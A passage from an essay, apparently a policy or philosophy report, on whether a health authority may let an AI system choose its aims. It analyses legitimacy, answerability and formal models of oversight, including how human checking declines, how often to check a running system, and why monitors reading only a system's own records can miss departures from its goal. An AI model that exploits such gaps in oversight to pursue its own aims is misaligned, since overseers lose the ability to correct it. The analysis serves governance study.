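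At level C the health authority could do well on the first two counts and still fail the third. Years of healthy life is a respectable aim, and the system might pursue it consistently. But whoever appointed the board authorised the board, not the system or the company that trained it, to set the region's aims. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, see this as a common effect of automation, because outside experts end up making policy through the software they build. Their example is COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool that gave its maker, Northpointe, influence over pretrial detention in the United States. Lazar points out that Northpointe's chief executive could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to change the definition of fairness. A developer whose system set aims for 20 health authorities would have similar power.

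Lazar also argues that power is legitimate only if reasonably competent citizens can find out whether it is. In one of Lazar's examples, a town appoints 100 litter constables through a secret random draw and keeps no record. A passer-by ordered to pick something up cannot tell a constable from an impostor, so the town has failed to give its constables any authority. A board that quietly let a system choose the region's aims would make the same mistake. Announcing the arrangement would help, but to judge whether the system had stayed within its limits, residents would also need to know enough about how it chose those aims.

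On this view the board owes its explanation mainly to the whole political community. It need not explain every transfer of money, as long as it can explain, when asked, how the arrangement works. That makes the duty fairly manageable at level B. At level C the board must also be able to explain the choice of aim, which shapes thousands of later decisions.

Lazar accepts the odd consequence that when a decision is well justified but the people who made it lacked authority, the person it affects often has no valid complaint, although everyone else does. The families of the dead patients could then have a weaker claim to an explanation than a healthy voter in the city. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, starts from the people a decision harms, and argues that someone who cannot have life-saving treatment deserves a decision by a person who appreciates what is at stake for that particular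 life, even if an AI system would have reached the same conclusion. Susienka concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that the public should debate which ones.

Susienka's argument draws on existing relationships, such as those between doctors and patients or between fellow citizens, so it applies most clearly to a doctor who decides whether one patient should stay on dialysis. Board members may never have met the 40 patients, and at level A they could have closed the unit from a spreadsheet without appreciating anything. But they could also have visited the unit before voting, so a human decision allows such attention but does not guarantee it.

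### Reasons that everyone could accept

A duty to give reasons means little if any reason is acceptable. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, imagines a bank whose software turns down a loan. The bank could cite the software's past success, the science behind it, or even divine providence, and the applicant might reject any of these. If the bank's standards decide which reasons are acceptable, accountability becomes a formality, but if the applicant's standards decide, one person with unusual beliefs can block a good system.

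Binns's solution is public reason, an idea from political philosophy that rules should rest on principles all reasonable people can accept, despite their different religions and moral outlooks. The philosopher David Estlund argues that even if the Pope knew God's will, a state could not justify coercing atheists by appealing to Catholic doctrine. Similarly, even if an AI system knew the best aim for a health service, the board could not expect residents to accept that aim just because the system was usually right about such things. The board would have to offer reasons that residents could weigh for themselves.

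Many systems are too complicated for anyone to explain each output, but Binns thinks this matters less if people know what the system is for. Someone using a search engine may care more about whether it favours popular pages or new ones than about exactly how it ranks them. This reply works quite well at level B, where the chief executive can tell the families that the board set the system to reduce avoidable deaths. It works less well at level C, where the families can learn that the system was pursuing years of healthy life, but the choice of that aim is itself an output that somebody needs to explain.

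A chair could justify counting years of healthy life by repeating the public reasons that health economists have given for it. But there are also acceptable public reasons for preventing deaths and for narrowing the gap between districts. Public reason would rule out an aim such as favouring one religion's patients, but it probably could not choose among these three. Stone and Mittelstadt also doubt that public reason can answer many of the questions about automated decisions, and have more hope for democratic authorisation. If several aims are acceptable, residents need a fair way of choosing one as well as a good argument for the one chosen.

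### The threat of algocracy

Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) gives the best-known argument that rule by algorithm is illegitimate. Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean a system in which algorithms structure and limit the ways people can take part in public decisions. A tax office that relies on software to decide whom to audit is already partly an algocracy.

The argument is based on one that Estlund made about "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best. Suppose there are right and wrong outcomes for public decisions, and some people are better at identifying the right ones. It seems to follow that those people should be in charge. Estlund resists this conclusion because the rest of the public might be unable to understand or accept the experts' reasons. Danaher thinks algorithms make the problem worse:

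1. A legitimate way of making public decisions must let people take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for people to do either.
3. So growing reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher illustrates the loss of understanding with Amazon's warehouses, where software puts each new item on whichever shelf has space. Workers know that this saves room and time, but they can't find anything without the software. Danaher thinks citizens need to understand the systems that govern them better than these workers understand the software. For example, citizens should be able to examine the factors a tax system uses to pick out likely evaders, not just know that it picks them out.

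Danaher does not want to get rid of these systems, because they can catch tax evaders whom an understaffed office would miss and might treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do. But he doubts that any single remedy would preserve both the benefits and public understanding. Human reviewers may be unable to follow the system, and if only experts can follow it, the public ends up deferring to the experts. Drugs or implants that improve people's reasoning would probably not improve it enough. Recording what officials do would not explain what their software does. If everyone had a personal AI adviser, people might just defer to it. Danaher notes that in teams of people and chess computers, top human players could be a handicap because they overruled the computer too often.

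Danaher was writing about data-mining software that produced scores and patterns, whereas an AI system in 2026 can write pages defending its chosen aim and answer follow-up questions. This weakens the argument's second premise with respect to understanding, though a fluent defence may not describe what actually led to the choice. It does little for participation, because residents could question the system at length without having any say in what it aims for.

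*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) argues that opacity alone does not make rule illegitimate. In its account, opaque government is wrong because it leads rulers to violate the public's rights and their own obligations. Algorithms do not seem to have such obligations in the relevant sense, so the usual standards of legitimacy apply to them with less force. This might be persuasive if a machine ruled alone, but the health authority is still a public body with a board, and it keeps its obligations to residents when it uses a system that has none.

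### Having someone who judged the ends

Investigators can often trace a decision to a person without finding anyone who thought about its purpose. *The Decision No One Authored* (Walton, 2026) describes a recruiter whose software ranks job applicants by how likely they are to be "high performers". The recruiter can overrule the software at any time, and the firm can name whoever signed each decision. But the software learned its definition of a high performer from old hiring records, and nobody at the firm chose that definition.

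Walton calls this an answerability gap. The chair of the health authority is answerable in the usual sense at level C, because the chair owes people a reply. Walton requires something more, which is that someone actually exercised the judgement that the reply would describe. He lists five points at which people can skip it, all of which could go wrong at level C:

- **Ends.** Somebody has to decide what the system is for. The system chose years of healthy life, and the board never considered whether it agreed.
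- **Standards.** Somebody has to decide what counts as a good result, independently of the system. If the authority measures success only in years of healthy life, the system is marking its own work against a standard it picked.
- **Verification.** Somebody has to check the system's output against the facts, such as the 70-minute journey to the next dialysis unit.
- **Acceptance.** Somebody has to decide that a proposal should become an action. If the closure goes ahead unless a manager objects by Friday, it can happen without anyone having decided on it.
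- **Final form.** Somebody has to stand behind the result, including harm they could have foreseen. The chair might do this at a press conference without having done any of the other four.

Walton considers all five points necessary, but not everyone involved has to deal with each one. People can settle ends and standards once, well in advance, while the other three arise with every decision. In Walton's good example, a doctor uses AI to draft notes. The medical profession has already settled what makes a good record, and the doctor adopted those standards on joining it. The doctor then checks each draft against what happened in the consultation, corrects it and signs it. A person has still exercised judgement at each point, even though the software may have written every word.

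The doctor's case suggests what a board could do at level C. Walton distinguishes adopting a set of values from buying a product that happens to contain them. If the system proposed years of healthy life as the aim, and the board debated it, compared it with the alternatives and voted for it, the aim would become the board's own. Level C would then largely become the arrangement Li and colleagues favour, in which AI advises and the principal authorises the goal. The board would have to do this before the system started moving money, because Walton does not think that being willing to defend an aim afterwards is the same as having chosen it.

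Walton never says how much thought adopting an aim requires. A board that approves a 90-page proposal in ten minutes has voted for the aim but hardly judged it. This problem isn't new, since many boards have inherited their aims from predecessors or copied them from a ministry template. Walton accepts that institutions often failed his standard before AI, and replies that AI makes such failures easier to commit and harder to notice. This seems right, but a board that had not discussed its aims for 20 years would lose less by handing them to an AI system than his argument suggests.

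Better alignment would not close this gap, because on Walton's view someone must still answer for goals even when they are good. Whether a goal is good is a separate question from whether anyone chose it responsibly. A system for sorting customer complaints might use a definition of urgency that everybody accepts, even though nobody using the system has considered it. A commander who knowingly deploys an unlawful weapon has made a real decision, even though it is a terrible one.

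### What central banks show

Societies already let unelected experts, such as central bankers, make decisions that affect millions of people. Legislators often give a central bank instrument independence but not goal independence, in Debelle and Fischer's terms from the 1990s. The usual reason for independence is that politicians may be tempted to loosen monetary policy before an election and leave their successors to deal with the inflation. A health board faces a similar temptation to keep a popular but ineffective clinic open in an election year, while a system at level B would not face that electoral pressure.

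The comparison supports level B quite well and counts against level C. Elected officials choose the aim, experts choose the methods, and everyone can see whether the experts succeeded. Debelle and Fischer's objection to letting a central bank choose its own trade-off between inflation and output applies just as well to a system that chooses between saving lives and narrowing the gap between districts. If the system also sets the aim, it is much harder to say that it has failed.

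The comparison with central banks has limits even at level B. A government can tell its central bank to keep inflation near 2 per cent, and everyone will know roughly what that means, but no single number captures what people want from a health service. A central bank governor can also explain an unpopular decision to a parliamentary committee and be denied reappointment. The AI system's developer could send someone to the committee, but that person would be explaining a decision they did not make.

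Central banks also have more say over their goals than the simple distinction implies. European treaties require the European Central Bank to keep prices stable, but the bank decided what rate of inflation counts as stable prices. In the United States, Congress asks the Federal Reserve to pursue both high employment and stable prices, and leaves it to balance the two. So a democracy can let unelected people settle part of a goal. But these officials choose within aims that lawmakers wrote down, and they publish their reasons under their own names. At level C the system picks the aim from a much wider range, and no official can give the system's reasons for its choice.

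### What administrative law requires of a delegate

A system that runs a whole service resembles a government agency more than a central bank. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws on American administrative law for rules about letting AI systems help govern AI, and the same rules could apply to a health authority. An agency usually knows more about its field than the legislature that created it or the courts that review it, and it may drift from its original purpose. Administrative law is meant to make use of the agency's expertise while limiting its discretion.

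When Congress delegates power to an agency, it must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and it must be especially explicit when it hands over a question of major importance. At level B the board meets this standard, because a reviewer can test decisions against the goal of reducing avoidable deaths over five years. An instruction to decide what the authority should aim for contains no such principle. However, American courts have accepted principles as loose as acting in the public interest, so a lawyer might argue that telling the system to run a good health service is enough. The rule is therefore useful to a board that wants to give clear instructions, but it would not force a careless one to do so.

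Other rules limit what a delegation may cover. Caputo suggests that people might need to keep control of certain decisions about AI, such as thresholds for critical risks and the use of autonomous AI in the military, or at least instruct and oversee the systems closely. A health board could make a similar list and, for example, require a board vote before the system closes any service whose patients would have to travel more than 45 minutes to the next one. That rule would have brought the dialysis unit back to the board at level B or C. The choice of a ten-year aim surely belongs on such a list if any decision does.

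Procedural rules help constrain an agency once it has power. Courts often cannot tell whether a technical decision was correct, but they can check whether the agency considered all the evidence and gave reasons. Those reasons must be the real ones, so an agency cannot invent a better justification after someone sues. The same requirement would stop the chair from defending the system's aim with arguments that played no part in choosing it. Agencies must also publish many proposed rules and consider public comments. Caputo values this partly because the people affected by a decision often know things that officials do not. For example, a few of the 40 dialysis patients could have told the authority what the road is like in January.

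The rule about real reasons is the hardest to transfer to an AI system. A court can read an agency's emails and question its staff, but an AI system's explanation may not match what produced its decision. Caputo hopes that AI will eventually do better than human agencies here, because researchers can study a model's internal workings and read the reasoning it writes out as it works. These methods are still imperfect, so the board, which needs the system's real reasons now, would be relying on future research to provide them.

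Unlike AI systems, officials can also object to their orders. Livermore's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) discusses Albania's announcement that an AI system would select all government suppliers, in contracts worth over a billion dollars a year. Livermore argues that democracies depend on some resistance from officials, because those who argue, delay and demand justifications make it harder for rulers to abuse their power. Economists usually treat such resistance as a problem, since the delegate fails to do what the principal wants. He thinks Albania's plan may be defensible as a way of fighting corruption, but that a government that automates too much will lose the people who might have told it to stop, and that isolated workers clicking "approve" would not replace them.

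Livermore assumes that an algorithm always carries out its orders, which is no longer quite true. AI models refuse some requests, and at level C the system doesn't take orders about the aim. But his point still applies to the staff who work under the system. In an ordinary authority, a senior nurse who thought the closure was cruel could argue with the manager, who could take it to the board. If the system chose the aim and the board thinks the aim is the system's to decide, the nurse has nobody to persuade.

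### Handing over goals on purpose

These arguments may overstate how well people choose goals. Boards listen to whoever presses them hardest, and a large city hospital can press harder than 40 dialysis patients. Board members may also share the prejudices of the class they come from. Danaher cites the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, who suggests that privileged people may distrust automated decisions partly because they can rely on human officials to favour them. A system that considered every resident equally might choose a fairer goal than the board has.

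Some writers on advanced AI go further and recommend deliberately leaving the specification of goals to the AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), calls this approach indirect normativity. People specify a process for working out the right values, rather than the values themselves, and the AI carries it out. In the best-known version, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes roughly that a very powerful AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought more clearly and had become more like the people they wish they were. The AI should act on those wishes where they agree.

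The case for indirect normativity starts from how often people have been wrong about morality. Societies that were sure of their values have defended slavery, and present-day values probably contain serious errors too. Any list of goals that today's programmers wrote would make those errors permanent. Yudkowsky also worries that programmers would impose their own values on everybody else, which he thinks they have no right to do. Indirect normativity tries to give everyone's wishes a role instead of leaving the future to a few engineers, so it answers some of the worries about authority that critics of algocracy have.

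A health board could try a modest version by telling the system to aim for whatever the region's residents would choose if they knew the medical facts and had time to discuss them. This is better than level C as it stands, where the board gave the system no guidance about how to pick an aim, because the board would have made a choice about the process that it could defend. Surveys and citizens' panels might also give the system some evidence about what residents would want.

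Well-informed residents might still disagree, as Tasioulas's account of incommensurable values suggests, and Yudkowsky's process gives little guidance where people's wishes conflict. Tasioulas also objects more generally to basing ethics on what people prefer. Preferences can reflect prejudice or adaptation to hardship, and adding them up can override someone's rights. Better information would correct some preferences, but a well-informed majority might still vote to close a dialysis unit that serves a minority. The result is also hard to check. If the system reports that residents would have chosen years of healthy life after long reflection, the actual residents cannot say whether it is right, because they have not done that reflection.

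### Good aims, endorsement and results

Even if the system finds an excellent aim, critics can reply that a good aim does not give anyone the authority to impose it. A retired doctor with a brilliant plan for the region cannot start moving the regional authority's money. It gives the board a reason to listen to her, and perhaps to adopt the plan, but the decision remains the board's. Stone and Mittelstadt argue more generally that being accurate, expert, efficient or fair is different from being entitled to decide.

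One of the two main answers from defenders of delegation is that results can confer authority. Danaher describes the view that a procedure should be judged entirely by its consequences, though he is not sure anyone holds it in its pure form. He gives weight to both procedures and results, since a procedure that treats everyone respectfully can still lead to disaster. If the system's aim saved 300 lives that the board's aim would not have saved, it would be callous to tell the survivors only that the procedure was wrong.

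Results do much less to justify an aim than to justify the means to it. At level B the authority can count deaths to see whether the system did what the board asked, but at level C it must first decide what to count. Gaining 5,000 years of healthy life shows that the system is good at pursuing its aim, but not that it chose the right one. The argument from results is strongest if the system does better on every measure people care about, so that deaths fall, healthy life increases and the gap between districts narrows. Almost nobody would then have grounds to prefer the board's old aims. In the dialysis case the measures conflict, and results alone cannot resolve the conflict.

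The other answer is that people can endorse the arrangement. If residents voted to let the system choose the region's health aims, critics would find it harder to say that it had no authority, since voters already let politicians decide many things that nobody mentioned during the campaign. Stone and Mittelstadt warn against treating public acceptance as proof of legitimacy, because the public can be mistaken. Volkswagen and Enron had good reputations until their misconduct came out. People are also reluctant to question institutions that have become part of their daily lives, so support for a system might grow just because it has been there for years. A formal vote is better than this passive acceptance, but still imperfect. Lazar compares authorisation to consent, which means little if people do not know what they are consenting to.

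The timing of the vote therefore matters. Residents who vote before the system has chosen an aim can vote only for a method of choosing, and the result may surprise them. After it has chosen, they can vote on the aim itself and on what it would mean for services such as dialysis. An informed vote at that stage would do much to give the aim authority, even though it originated with a machine. Lazar adds that people must be able to withdraw their authorisation, so the vote could not be final. Someone in the region would still have to be able to describe another aim and argue for it, which might become harder after ten years of leaving such questions to the system.

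## Formal models of authority, checking and accountability

A board that delegates to an AI system usually keeps the right to overrule it. How much control that right gives the board depends on how often someone acting for it knows enough to use the right, and on how far the system gets before anyone checks its work. Economists and computer scientists have modelled both factors, as well as how to divide responsibility afterwards.

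### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, model a principal and an agent who are looking for a worthwhile project. The principal learns the payoffs of the options with probability E, and the agent learns them with probability e. Each has a favourite project. If the principal knows the payoffs, she picks her own favourite, whatever the agent recommends. If only the agent knows them, she approves the agent's proposal, because a blind choice would probably be worse. If neither knows them, they undertake no project. The principal therefore makes the actual choice in a share E of cases, and the agent makes it in a share (1 − E) × e.

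Suppose a manager reviews the 300 budget changes the system proposes for the health board each week and has time to understand one in ten, while the system understands nine in ten. With E = 0.1 and e = 0.9, the manager really decides 10 per cent of the changes, or 30. The system decides 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent, or 243, and the other 27 lapse. The manager still has formal authority and signs all 273 changes that go ahead.

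The right to overrule matters even less than these figures suggest. It makes no difference when only the system understands a change, because the manager signs anyway, or when only the manager understands it, because the system then has no rival proposal. It matters only when both understand the change and disagree about it. Both understand it in 0.1 × 0.9 = 9 per cent of cases, so if the board handed over all formal authority and everyone kept working as before, at most 27 decisions a week would change.

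Approving blindly is rational here because the model assumes that the agent's preferred option always does the principal some good. That assumption fails if a budget change leaves dialysis patients unable to reach treatment. Aghion and Tirole point out that when some options are harmful, a principal who doesn't understand them can still refuse approval until the agent has ruled out the harmful ones. For example, the manager could reject any closure proposed without proof that every patient can reach another unit within 45 minutes. This takes much less time than understanding the whole change, but somebody has to know in advance which harms to ask about.

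### Why checking declines

A low E can be the principal's best choice, because in the model she checks until the effort of checking further outweighs the benefit. That benefit is (1 − αe)B, where B is the value of her favourite option and α is the fraction of B that she gets, on average, from the agent's favourite. If e = 0.9 and α = 0.6, the benefit is 0.46B. If the system gets better at proposing what the board wants and α rises to 0.95, the benefit falls to about 0.15B, so the board should check much less. But Aghion and Tirole treat α as known. A board that overestimates α will check too little, and will then see too few of the system's decisions to discover the overestimate.

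With human agents, a boss's inattention also has a benefit. An employee who expects to always be overruled has less reason to look for good projects, so a distracted boss gets more initiative. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm should always overload its managers somewhat, because overload makes their promise not to interfere believable. An AI system works just as hard whether or not anyone is likely to overrule it, so in their model overload loses its benefit but still reduces control. Tomašev and colleagues want organisations to establish how many AI agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors, and Aghion and Tirole's model gives a health board no reason to exceed that number.

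*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model to a worker who shares a task with an AI system. The system knows the answer with a fixed probability, and the worker decides how hard to think. In the simplest example, when the AI has the final say, the worker's chance of knowing the answer is one minus the AI's. If the AI knows the answer in 90 per cent of cases, the worker therefore knows it in 10 per cent, the same figures as for the manager above. The worker is more likely to know the answer when given the final say. The chance rises to 46 per cent, for example, if the worker benefits 60 per cent as much from the employer's favourite option as from their own.

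A mediocre system can be worse than none. In the same example, suppose the worker's favourite option gives the employer 90 per cent of the possible benefit. The employer would then do better with no AI than with one that has the final say and finds the answer less than about 89 per cent of the time. Athey and colleagues also describe cases in which the employer gains from a deliberately biased system, because workers stay alert to avoid its recommendations.

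Their worker cares about which option wins, but *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) gets a similar result for a reviewer who cares only about being right. Suppose the reviewer would be right 95 per cent of the time after careful thought, and the AI is right 90 per cent of the time. If a right decision is worth 10 to the reviewer and a wrong one −10, careful thought adds an average of 5 per cent of 20, or 1. A reviewer who values avoiding the effort at 2 will accept the AI's answer, even knowing that their own would be more likely to be right. The paper proposes a bonus for decisions that people make independently. Real reviewers also take shortcuts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

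These models show how responsibility could shift to an overseer who never really decided anything, even if nobody was careless. How often this happens depends on E, e and α, which nobody has measured for a health authority.

A board can also let the system act first and intervene later. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation. In their model, the principal intervenes only when the loss from a decision exceeds the cost of reversing it. If reopening the dialysis unit would cost 3 million and the board thinks reopening is worth 2 million, it will leave the unit closed even after concluding the closure was a mistake.

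Aghion and Tirole report that legal specialists in the 1990s increasingly supported tying liability to real authority, so that directors with fewer activities to supervise would be more liable for each. This seems fair to an overloaded director, but it would also let a health board reduce its liability by taking on more than it could supervise.

### Who draws up the options

Aghion and Tirole's principal gets her favourite option once she knows what the options are. But a board that relies on an AI system to draw up the options may not be able to get the proposal it wants. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Taejin Park models a system that leans towards one of two options under neutral instructions. The organisation can change the instructions, but the developer's training limits how far this can shift the system's choices. Park measures the shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard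 measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. To become evenly split, a system that picks one option 90 per cent of the time has to move 0.51 units, compared with 1.61 at 99 per cent and 2.76 at 99.9 per cent.

Park also compared one model before and after alignment training. After training, the model was much less able to change its recommendation, even when circumstances justified a change. The training also changed which stakeholders the model favoured, so an organisation that adopts such a model takes on some of the developer's priorities.

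The board can still refuse a proposal, but refusing doesn't produce an alternative. If the system recommends closing small units 99 times in 100, the board has to make its own case for keeping one open, and it lacks the knowledge to do so. According to *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026), AI agents give actual control, as distinct from formal control, to whoever designs and configures them, because that person sets the agent's objective, the actions open to it and the data it relies on. That person could be the developer or a junior employee of the health authority who wrote the system's instructions.

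An AI system can also have partial authority. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) gives the AI's recommendation a weight between 0 and 1, and the rest goes to a recommendation from an independently validated process. If the AI recommends spending 10 million on stroke care, the finance office's established method suggests 6 million, and the AI's weight is 0.25, the authority spends 7 million. The weight changes with outside evidence of the system's reliability, while the system's stated confidence has little effect. In Dixon's simulations, this adaptive policy did best when the AI was good, improving or fragile. When the AI was persistently poor, immediately shifting weight towards the validated process worked better.

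Averaging suits budgets better than closures, because a dialysis unit either stays open or closes. It also requires a second opinion that the organisation can produce without the AI. At level C there is no validated method for choosing the region's aims, so the board would have no second opinion to average with the AI's.

### How far apart to space the checks

Li and colleagues explain why a system's own records may not be enough to check it. If a system would leave exactly the same record whether or not it had kept to its goal, a monitor that reads only the record must give the same verdict in both cases, so it will be wrong in one. Their example is an entry in a paper's bibliography, which looks the same whether or not the cited work exists. The health authority's record of a 70-minute journey likewise looks the same whether or not the road is passable in January. Adding more monitors to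 read that record would not help, so somebody has to ask the patients.

Li and colleagues use the term "anchor" for a point where such outside information or judgement enters. They also prove that no procedure can determine, for every system, whether it will keep its goal forever. People therefore have to check running systems and decide how often to do so.

To answer it, they divide the work into steps, such as one budget change along with the system's own tests of it. Each step is correct with probability at least p, provided the earlier ones were. The designer picks a target τ, the chance that every step between one check and the next is correct. The longest permitted run follows from these two numbers:

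1. A run of L steps is entirely correct with probability at least p^L.
2. To meet the target, p^L must be at least τ.
3. Taking logarithms gives L × ln p ≥ ln τ.
4. Since p is below 1, ln p is negative, and dividing by it reverses the inequality: L ≤ ln τ / ln p.
5. The longest run is the largest whole number that satisfies this, or L* = ⌊ln τ / ln p⌋.

With p = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, the ratio is 0.693 / 0.0513 = 13.5, so the system can take 13 steps between checks. Raising the target τ to 0.9 lowers the ratio to 0.105 / 0.0513 = 2.05, which allows only 2 steps. A more reliable system, with p = 0.99, could take 68 steps at the lower target and 10 at the higher one.

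With a target of 0.5, almost half of the runs could contain an error, and Li and colleagues rely on the checks to catch these errors. In their illustration, a system takes 100 steps with eight checks, and each check corrects at least 99 per cent of the faulty runs that reach it. The chance that at least one check lets an error through is then at most 3.8 per cent. By the same formula, the limit would be 33 per cent if the checks corrected only 90 per cent of faulty runs, and 89 per cent if they corrected half. A schedule of checks therefore gives little protection if the person making them has too much to review, like the manager with 300 changes.

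The formula also doesn't prove that frequent checks are better than one good check at the end. A single final check that corrects 99 per cent of errors has a limit of about 1 per cent, compared with 3.8 per cent for eight checks. But the two limits measure different things, because the limit for eight checks includes errors that slipped past an early check even if someone repaired them later. A final check might be enough for work that people can undo, but a review at the end of year five cannot help a patient who died in year four. Li and colleagues want a check before any serious irreversible action, which would surely include closing a dialysis unit.

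They sort tasks into five tiers, and one project can include several:

| Tier | Example in the health authority | Where people's judgement enters |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanically verifiable | Matching payments to invoices | People review the rules and the checking software in advance |
| Statistically auditable | Sorting referrals by urgency | People audit samples at intervals |
| Long and open-ended | Moving money between programmes for five years | People check at most L* steps apart and before irreversible actions |
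| Goal-generating | Choosing the region's health aims | The board sets and revises the aims, with advice from AI |
| Needing an answerable signature | Declaring a new ward safe to open | A named person signs, with the evidence, time and power to refuse |

### Steps towards a goal that nobody has set

The formula can't be applied in the goal-generating tier. In this model, a step is correct or incorrect relative to the principal's goal, and in this tier the principal is still deciding what that goal is. Li and colleagues therefore enter "n/a" for goal-generating tasks when they grade how far people can verify the output of each kind of task.

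Suppose a system at level C makes 20 budget decisions. Nineteen of them serve the aim of more years of healthy life, but only eight serve the aim of narrowing the gap between rich and poor districts. Then p is 0.95 for the first aim and 0.4 for the second. With τ = 0.5, the system could take 13 steps between checks if the region's aim were more years of healthy life, but not even one if its aim were to narrow the gap. No test of the system can settle which number is right, because that depends on the region's aim.

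A system that chose its own aim could therefore truthfully report that 95 per cent of its steps were correct, even if people in the region wanted something else. Once the board has adopted an aim, it can measure p and space its checks as at level B. Li and colleagues leave society to judge whether the aim is legitimate, so the board still has to justify the aim on other grounds.

### A theorem about unassigned responsibility

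Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that above a certain level of autonomy there is no acceptable way to divide responsibility for some outcomes, however good the oversight. They require any division to satisfy four axioms:

- Attributability: only those whose actions affected the outcome can hold responsibility for it.
- Foreseeability: nobody's share can exceed the probability of the outcome, given their own action and what they knew at the time.
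- Non-vacuity: at least one participant holds more than a trivial share.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies to loops in which people and AI systems keep responding to one another. Each AI system has a compound autonomy, which is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. Executive autonomy is the chance that the system acts outside what its supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy is roughly the share of the system's beliefs that someone could not work out from the supervisor's. For a loop of |C| members the threshold is 1 − 1/|C|. If every AI system in the loop has a compound autonomy above the threshold, no division of responsibility satisfies all four axioms. With Λ for the lowest compound autonomy in the loop, the proof goes like this:

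1. Some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop. By attributability, only those members can hold responsibility for them.
2. The AI systems are partly unpredictable to everyone else in the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga infer that no member can give the outcome a probability above 1 − Λ.
3. By foreseeability, no member's share can exceed 1 − Λ, so together the members hold at most |C| × (1 − Λ).
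4. Completeness requires the total to be 1, which is impossible if Λ is greater than 1 − 1/|C|.

Suppose the health board and an AI planner form a two-member loop in which the planner proposes budgets, the board reacts, and the planner adjusts. If the planner's executive and epistemic autonomy are both 0.9, its compound autonomy is 0.81, above the threshold of 0.5. The board and the planner can then each hold at most 0.19 of the responsibility, or 0.38 together, which leaves 0.62 unassigned. If machines cannot be responsible at all, the planner's 0.19 has no proper holder either.

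Tibebu and Shemtaga's own examples are less alarming. In a hospital, a loop of one doctor and two AI tools has a compound autonomy of 0.175, against a threshold of 0.667. A trading firm comes close, at 0.621, and its systems' autonomy has to rise to 0.7 before a tenth of the responsibility goes unassigned. The theorem does not apply at any level of autonomy if there is no loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga therefore suggest that organisations stop AI agents from adapting to reviewers' responses within the same round of decisions. The health board would lose some control if it did this, because it can correct a planner that adjusts to its objections.

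They also say that transparency and audits cannot solve the problem at a fixed level of autonomy. But a good explanation can still help, because it lowers autonomy as they define it. If the board came to understand the planner well enough to lower its epistemic autonomy from 0.9 to 0.5, the compound figure would fall to 0.45, which is below the threshold, even though the planner would be acting as freely as before.

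### Problems with the theorem

The foreseeability axiom is hard to accept. If someone loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at a stranger, the chance of killing the stranger is one in six. If the stranger dies, the axiom limits the shooter's responsibility for the death to one sixth. Nobody else acted, so no one is responsible for the other five sixths. The axioms can therefore conflict even without an AI system or a loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that an acceptable division of responsibility always exists below their threshold, but they assume that the participants' probabilities add up to at least 1, and here the total is only one sixth. The law does not follow the axiom either, since strict liability does not depend on foresight.

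In this theorem, adding people to a loop makes responsibility easier to assign, contrary to the usual worry that it gets lost when many hands contribute to a decision. With a compound autonomy of 0.81, a loop of two leaves 0.62 unassigned, a loop of three leaves 0.43, and a loop of five leaves 0.05. A loop of six leaves nothing unassigned, because six shares of 0.19 come to more than 1. The board could thus close the gap by adding four officials who understand the planner no better than the board does. Non-vacuity would prevent this only if it required someone to hold more than 0.19. One sentence in Tibebu and Shemtaga's discussion states the effect backwards, although their thresholds of 0.5 for two members and 0.9 for ten are right.

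Adding obedient software to the loop has a similar effect, because the theorem uses the lowest compound autonomy among the loop's AI systems. If the planner had to pass its budgets through a simple program that always did as people told it, the lowest figure would fall to zero. The loop would then count as governable, even though the planner was as unpredictable as before.

The theorem also has little bearing on who chooses the goals. Tibebu and Shemtaga define a measure of how far the system's objective differs from its supervisor's, but the threshold does not depend on it. A planner that shares the board's aims and one that has replaced them can have the same compound autonomy, and would then leave the same share of responsibility unassigned. Different aims might matter indirectly, by leading the planner to do more things that the board would not approve, but the theorem does not directly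 distinguish level B from level C.

The most serious fault is in step 2 of the proof. Tibebu and Shemtaga show that the members of the loop have little information about the outcome, and wrongly conclude that none of them can give it a high probability. Nobody needs information to predict something that is nearly certain. A person who has never seen a forecast for the Sahara can be almost sure that it will not snow there tomorrow. Suppose the board and the planner, between them, are 95 per cent likely to close some small unit within five years, though nobody can tell which. Both can then foresee the closure of a small unit with a probability of 0.95, not 0.19, and their shares could easily add up to 1.

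The appendix has a better formula, based on Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that limits how far information can shift a probability. The resulting ceiling is the outcome's baseline probability plus a term that depends on information, but the lemma in the main proof leaves out the baseline. With the baseline restored, the argument works only for outcomes that were fairly unlikely to begin with, such as the closure of this particular unit. A board that cannot follow its planner's reasoning will have trouble foreseeing those outcomes. This is essentially a quantitative version of Matthias's point about unpredictable machines, and the same reply about foreseeable kinds of harm applies.

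Tibebu and Shemtaga also simulated 3,000 groups of people and AI systems, and every result matched the theorem. This was almost guaranteed, because they calculated the unassigned share with the theorem's own formula. They acknowledge that the simulations test only the model's internal consistency, and that testing its realism would require measuring autonomy in working systems.

They also accept that the impossibility disappears if responsibility requires only that the group as a whole caused the outcome. Pettit makes this kind of argument for blaming organisations. Someone who already holds the health authority responsible as a body does not need to divide the blame into shares that add up to 1.

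### Who could have prevented it

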